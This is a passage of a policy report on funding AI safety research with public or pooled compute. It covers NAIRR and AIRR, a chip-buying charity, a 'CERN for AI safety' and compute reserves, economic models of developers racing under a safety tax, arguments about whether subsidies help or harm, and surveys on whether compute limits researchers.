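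Teams could also split a large project into several small requests. NAIRR allows a researcher to hold more than one project at a time, so reviewers would need to add up a team's awards. A sensible tiered system would also require closer review for certain subjects, such as toxins and pathogens, whatever the size of the request.

### A charity that buys chips

*Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a charity that would raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips and share them among academics and nonprofits working on AI safety and other public-interest research. Donors could earmark money for particular subjects, perhaps on condition that part of the money went to whatever the charity considered most important.

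The post also claims that the charity would slow down the leading AI companies by using chips they might otherwise have bought. The effect would be small unless the charity were very large. Depriving OpenAI alone of 1% of the compute it was using at the end of 2025 would require about 17,000 H100s, and chipmakers might respond to the extra demand by producing more.

One reply to the post asked why the charity shouldn't just give researchers cash. Heim and Anderljung raised the same question about a British fund and listed some possible answers, such as university purchasing rules that make compute hard to buy and the better prices large buyers can negotiate. Another reply suggested that GPU-hours may become much more valuable, in which case the charity would gain from owning chips but not from holding ordinary credits.

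The post conceded that running a data centre was probably "way too much overhead". This weakens the claim about slowing companies down, because if the charity only rented capacity, it might mostly displace other cloud customers, which buying chips was meant to avoid.

### A "CERN for AI safety"

Governments could instead pool their money to fund a "CERN for AI Safety", one of the versions of a "CERN for AI" that Sastry and colleagues describe. It would concentrate on understanding and controlling how AI systems behave. Because the project would be publicly funded, it would not need to sell products. Its members could halt the work if they thought the next phase was too risky.

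Rivals have cooperated on expensive science before, such as the International Space Station. Sastry and colleagues suggest that member countries could build trust by raising their contributions gradually and withholding money if they became worried. The more each country contributes, the less likely it is to be hiding a project of similar size.

The paper acknowledges drawbacks to a CERN for AI in general. Such a project could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and the record of international technology regulation is mixed. In the worst case, an oppressive government could gain control of the project and monopolise the technology. There is also no broad agreement on how to govern such a body. Several separate projects might make faster progress on safety, because they could try different approaches and share what worked.

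A laboratory that only studied safety would give a would-be monopolist less to seize. But the laboratory would still need advanced models to study. If it trained its own, it would take on many of the risks of a frontier developer, and if it relied on companies' models, it would face the same problem of persuading the companies to share them.

### A compute reserve

Under a compute reserve, one government or a group of them would buy most or all of the leading manufacturers' best AI chips at market prices, then resell or rent them out at a chosen pace to give safety research time to catch up. This would affect everyone who wants advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues compare the idea to oil reserves and central banks.

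In one proposal, officials running a chip reserve would review the evidence every six months. If AI seemed to be advancing faster than society could adapt, they might supply half of each order and hold the rest for at least another six months. They could publish the safety measures they wanted to see before releasing more. Meanwhile, they could rent out the held chips for graphics or lower-risk AI projects. They could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers they had not vetted.

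The reserve would slow AI progress without stopping it, since companies would still have their existing chips and could keep improving their algorithms. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments would have to pay a great deal up front, that their purchases would probably raise the price of compute, and that chips lose value in storage. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, and a chip's value falls accordingly, a chip would lose about 13–16% of its value after six months in the reserve. Renting out the chips would recover some of this loss.

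Their more serious worry is that a reserve could give its member states, or the few officials running it, excessive power over a whole field of technology. Societies rarely grant such power, and it could be misused in many ways. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether it would ever be wise to trust policymakers with it.

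## Whether subsidised compute makes AI safer

A compute subsidy makes safety research cheaper, but it usually makes building more capable models cheaper too. Whether it makes AI safer depends largely on who gets the compute and whether they are racing other developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a case in which rival developers compete to build an advanced AI system and could cause a disaster along the way.

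### Cheaper compute in a race

Each developer in the model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If Xp is the compute it spends on performance and Xs the compute it spends on safety, its levels of performance (p) and safety (s) are:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at performance work and safety work. The exponents β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to extra compute. For example, if β = 0.5, a developer has to quadruple the compute it uses for performance work to double its performance.

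The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When θ is large, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. When θ is zero or negative, there is no such penalty. This might happen if customers only bought safe products, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

The safety level s is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so its probability of causing none is s/(1 + s). If s is 4, the odds are four to one and the probability is 80%. A developer's chance of winning the race is its own performance divided by the total performance of all the developers. The winner collects a prize unless a developer causes a disaster, which imposes a cost on every developer.

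Suppose compute gets cheaper and two identical developers each buy c times as much, keeping the same split between safety and performance. The extra safety compute multiplies s by c^α, but the better performance divides it by c^(θβ). So s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), and it falls whenever θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α = β = 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and both developers double their compute. If each starts with s = 4, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

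| θ | Change in s | New s | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 4.76 | 68% |
| 1 | none | 4 | 64% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 2.83 | 55% |

The developers could protect safety by spending a larger share on it. At θ = 2, a developer that doubles its performance compute needs four times as much safety compute to keep s where it was. But it has a reason to spend less than that, because safety spending doesn't improve its chance of winning and also protects its rival. Jensen and colleagues let the developers choose their spending freely and used a computer to find the equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Cheaper compute for identical rivals still lowered safety exactly when θ exceeded α/β.

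It is unclear which side of the threshold real AI development is on. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that results on some safety benchmarks improve steadily with compute, but they acknowledge that researchers have studied this far less than how performance improves with compute.

### Subsidising one developer

A government could instead give cheap compute to a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy brings the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. Smaller subsidies, however, can lower safety unless θ is fairly low. The result also assumes that the prize has a fixed size, but a developer that wanted ever better performance for its own sake might keep pursuing it even with no rivals left. The policy would also create a monopoly over a powerful technology,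 which many people would consider a danger in itself.

For modest subsidies, Jensen and colleagues mostly looked at halving one developer's compute price. When θ is moderately high, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising the one behind, because helping the one behind makes the race closer. When θ is very high, subsidising nobody is safest.

Subsidising the more careful developer can also reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues define a careful developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is the better choice. If the careful developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the subsidy may reduce safety because the rival cuts corners to catch up. Had the rival received the subsidy instead, the careful developer would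 have cut fewer corners to catch up. Any government that hopes to make AI safer by backing a slightly more responsible national champion faces this risk.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model at many chosen combinations of parameters but did not prove them, so there may be exceptions. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a shorter summary, Jensen writes that changing prices alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

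A later model also suggests that extra safety compute cannot fully make up for a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each gain from finishing first but bear only part of the risk their speed creates. They complete the final stage of AI development in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much compute goes to research would extend it to 69 months. Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the common rule cuts it to 4%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the exact percentages. Adding companies makes each of them race harder, which is a reason not to use public compute to create another frontier developer.

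Most recipients of public compute, such as a professor who uses a NAIRR award to study how models represent ideas, are not in this race. Jensen and colleagues note that their warnings about careful developers don't apply to someone who cares only about safety. Their model fits general subsidies to AI companies much better. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two such subsidies in China. Beijing's city government spends 100 million yuan a year to cover up to 30% of the computing costs of firms that provide large AI models, and Shenzhen's spends 500 million yuan to cover up to 50%. In that paper's model, such subsidies benefit consumers but sometimes cost more than they are worth. The paper doesn't estimate their effect on safety.

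### Arguments that public compute helps

Companies have a financial interest in how safe their models appear, so it is useful for people with no such interest to check them. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional made this case soon after the NAIRR pilot began. It argued that companies were publishing less of their research, that public research should at least keep pace with theirs, and that unsolved problems such as alignment and interpretability need as many people as possible working on them.

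One reply is that scrutiny needs access to the models, which compute alone doesn't provide. Another is that subsidised research may repeat companies' private work, since the newsletter itself reports that the leading companies have already tried most of the ideas that academics try. Repeated work still has some value once published, because a regulator can't use a result it has never seen. The argument for scrutiny seems convincing for openly available models, which outsiders can study as soon as they have the chips.

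Supporters also hope that public compute will make power over AI less concentrated. The programmes, including AIRR after its planned expansion, are too small to do this by creating serious competitors. A programme big enough to do so might also worsen the race between AI developers. Public compute could more plausibly spread expertise, so that governments and journalists can consult experts who don't work for the companies selling AI.

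The third argument is that companies neglect safety research because everyone benefits from it, including their rivals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6% of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. The estimate relied on rough labels, and safety research can be hard to distinguish from other work.

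A small share of a company's compute can still be much more than a government has. Gan also cites an estimate that about 60% of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went on research. Applying both percentages to Epoch AI's estimate of the company's fleet gives:

1,190,000 × 0.6 × 0.06 ≈ 43,000 H100-equivalents

That is about eight times as many chips as Isambard-AI has for every kind of research that AIRR supports. If Anthropic moved one more percentage point of its fleet to safety, it would add about 12,000 chips, over twice as many as Isambard-AI has. Governments that want more safety research may therefore achieve more by influencing how companies divide their own compute. Public compute is better suited to questions that companies have little reason to ask, such as whether their safety claims are true.

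### Arguments that it does harm

Public compute may speed up capability research, and the resulting ideas spread beyond the researchers who receive the compute. NAIRR requires its users to publish, so if a university uses an award to develop a more efficient training method, any company can adopt it.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, shows that many algorithmic innovations have needed little compute. The paper lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that were used in two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. A limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations. A quarter needed hardware for testing but negligible total computation.

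The experiments for the transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, a single chip could do this in about 28 hours:

4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4) = 100,000 seconds

AIRR's smallest type of award provides up to 10,000 GPU-hours, enough to run the same experiments about 360 times. So even a small award can support research that speeds up the whole field.

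The same evidence partly answers the objection. If many important ideas need only a few chips, researchers can often find them without a subsidy, so a subsidy may not speed up their discovery by much. This could change as experiments grow. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, Barnett found that the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical one would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, about half of AIRR's largest award. His figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so finding these ideas took more computation than they show.

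*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that small academic projects drive much of the progress. It suggests that many measured efficiency gains may come more from developers training at ever larger scale than from a long series of new ideas. If so, the companies' growth in compute matters far more than university research.

Spreading ideas could even reduce racing between companies. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Public programmes fall far short of this, because companies can use the findings that university researchers publish while keeping their own secret.

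Safety research can also advance capabilities, for instance when a method for making a model follow instructions makes it a better product. In Gan's simulations of a regulator dividing up a company's compute, not knowing whether safety work had this side effect worsened outcomes much more than not knowing how productive the work was. Reviewers of safety proposals should probably ask directly whether the work could advance capabilities.

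A second objection is that public programmes might support dangerous projects, since their reviewers mostly assess scientific merit. Smaller awards are less worrying because a malicious team could rent a few chips commercially anyway. Tiered access would address some of the remaining risk.

Limits on the size of awards do not address dilution, the concern that most of the compute will go to other fields. If a tenth of a programme's compute goes to safety, a funder has to provide ten GPU-hours to get one for safety. This is a strong argument against using a general programme as the main way to fund safety, when a dedicated fund could put all of its compute into the subject. It is not an argument against public compute in general, since research on fusion or medicine may be well worth paying for.

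Finally, the money may strengthen the companies whose dominance the programmes are meant to reduce. Davies and Vipra call this "value capture". They recommend protecting public compute strategies from industry lobbying, attaching conditions to access, and using government purchasing as part of a wider plan for the compute industry. Hyperdimensional argues that owning machines is much cheaper in the long run than renting them. The effect on the AI race is probably small at present. Isambard-AI has about 0.3% as many chips as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so the order for its chips can't have changed chipmakers' plans much.

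### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Subsidised compute can help safety only if a lack of compute is holding researchers back. The best-known evidence that it isn't comes from CSET's survey of AI researchers, which Micah Musser and colleagues ran in 2022 and published in 2023. They compiled a list of about 31,000 people in the United States, mostly researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, with some industry engineers. Less than 2% of the list responded, giving 410 complete and 123 partial replies.

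In a survey by Gelles and colleagues, 90% of respondents called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

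The survey took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the field has changed a great deal since. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers on their most compute-intensive projects, which would be surprising for frontier work today. Only 84 respondents worked for companies with more than 500 employees. With so few replies, the people who answered may also differ from those who didn't.

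Researchers who already used the most compute worried most about not having enough. They would probably also be the keenest to apply for more, so CSET warned that offering large amounts of compute could widen existing inequalities.

More recently, Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 authors. They found a modest link between citations and the number of GPUs used, and a stronger one between citations and total computing speed. At one major conference, rejected papers used less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

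Published papers often understate how much compute the research needed. Hao and colleagues compared papers with their authors' own accounts where they could, and 46% of those authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the paper.

Compute needs vary widely with the type of research. Papers on pretraining used significantly more GPUs than papers on adapting or running existing models. Papers on security, which includes defending models against attacks, tended to use fewer GPUs than other papers, although the difference could be due to chance. So more compute would probably help safety researchers little if they test finished models with prompts, but a lot if they need to train many versions of a model to see when a dangerous behaviour appears.

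### Cash or compute

Many researchers share economists' preference for cash. In CSET's survey, 325 respondents thought government grants would be useful, and 268 thought the same of government compute. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers value flexibility. One respondent said that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need, and another would rather see taxes fund people for decades than hardware for a few years.

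A gift of compute sometimes works like cash. Suppose a laboratory spends $50,000 a year on cloud computing and receives $40,000 worth for free. It can cut its own cloud bill to $10,000 and spend the savings on staff. If it receives $100,000 worth, it can save at most $50,000 and has to use the rest on computing it had not chosen to buy, so it would rather have $100,000 in cash.

Compute is hard to earmark for safety when the recipient already has plenty. A company that receives free GPU-hours for safety research can move its own chips from safety to capability work, so the subsidy ends up supporting capability work. To prevent this, a funder would need to know how much compute the company was already using for safety and require it to keep using that much of its own. Few companies could easily prove that they were doing so. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and says it does not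 assess that compute by individual workload.

Most academics have no budget for cloud computing, so free compute is more likely to lead to research that would not otherwise happen. It can also cost less than an equivalent grant if the government already owns the machines.

A funder that doesn't know what safety researchers lack could offer successful applicants a choice between GPU-hours and cash worth somewhat less. Groups short of compute would take the GPU-hours, and those short of people would take the cash. Their choices would also be better evidence of what limits safety research than a general survey from 2022.
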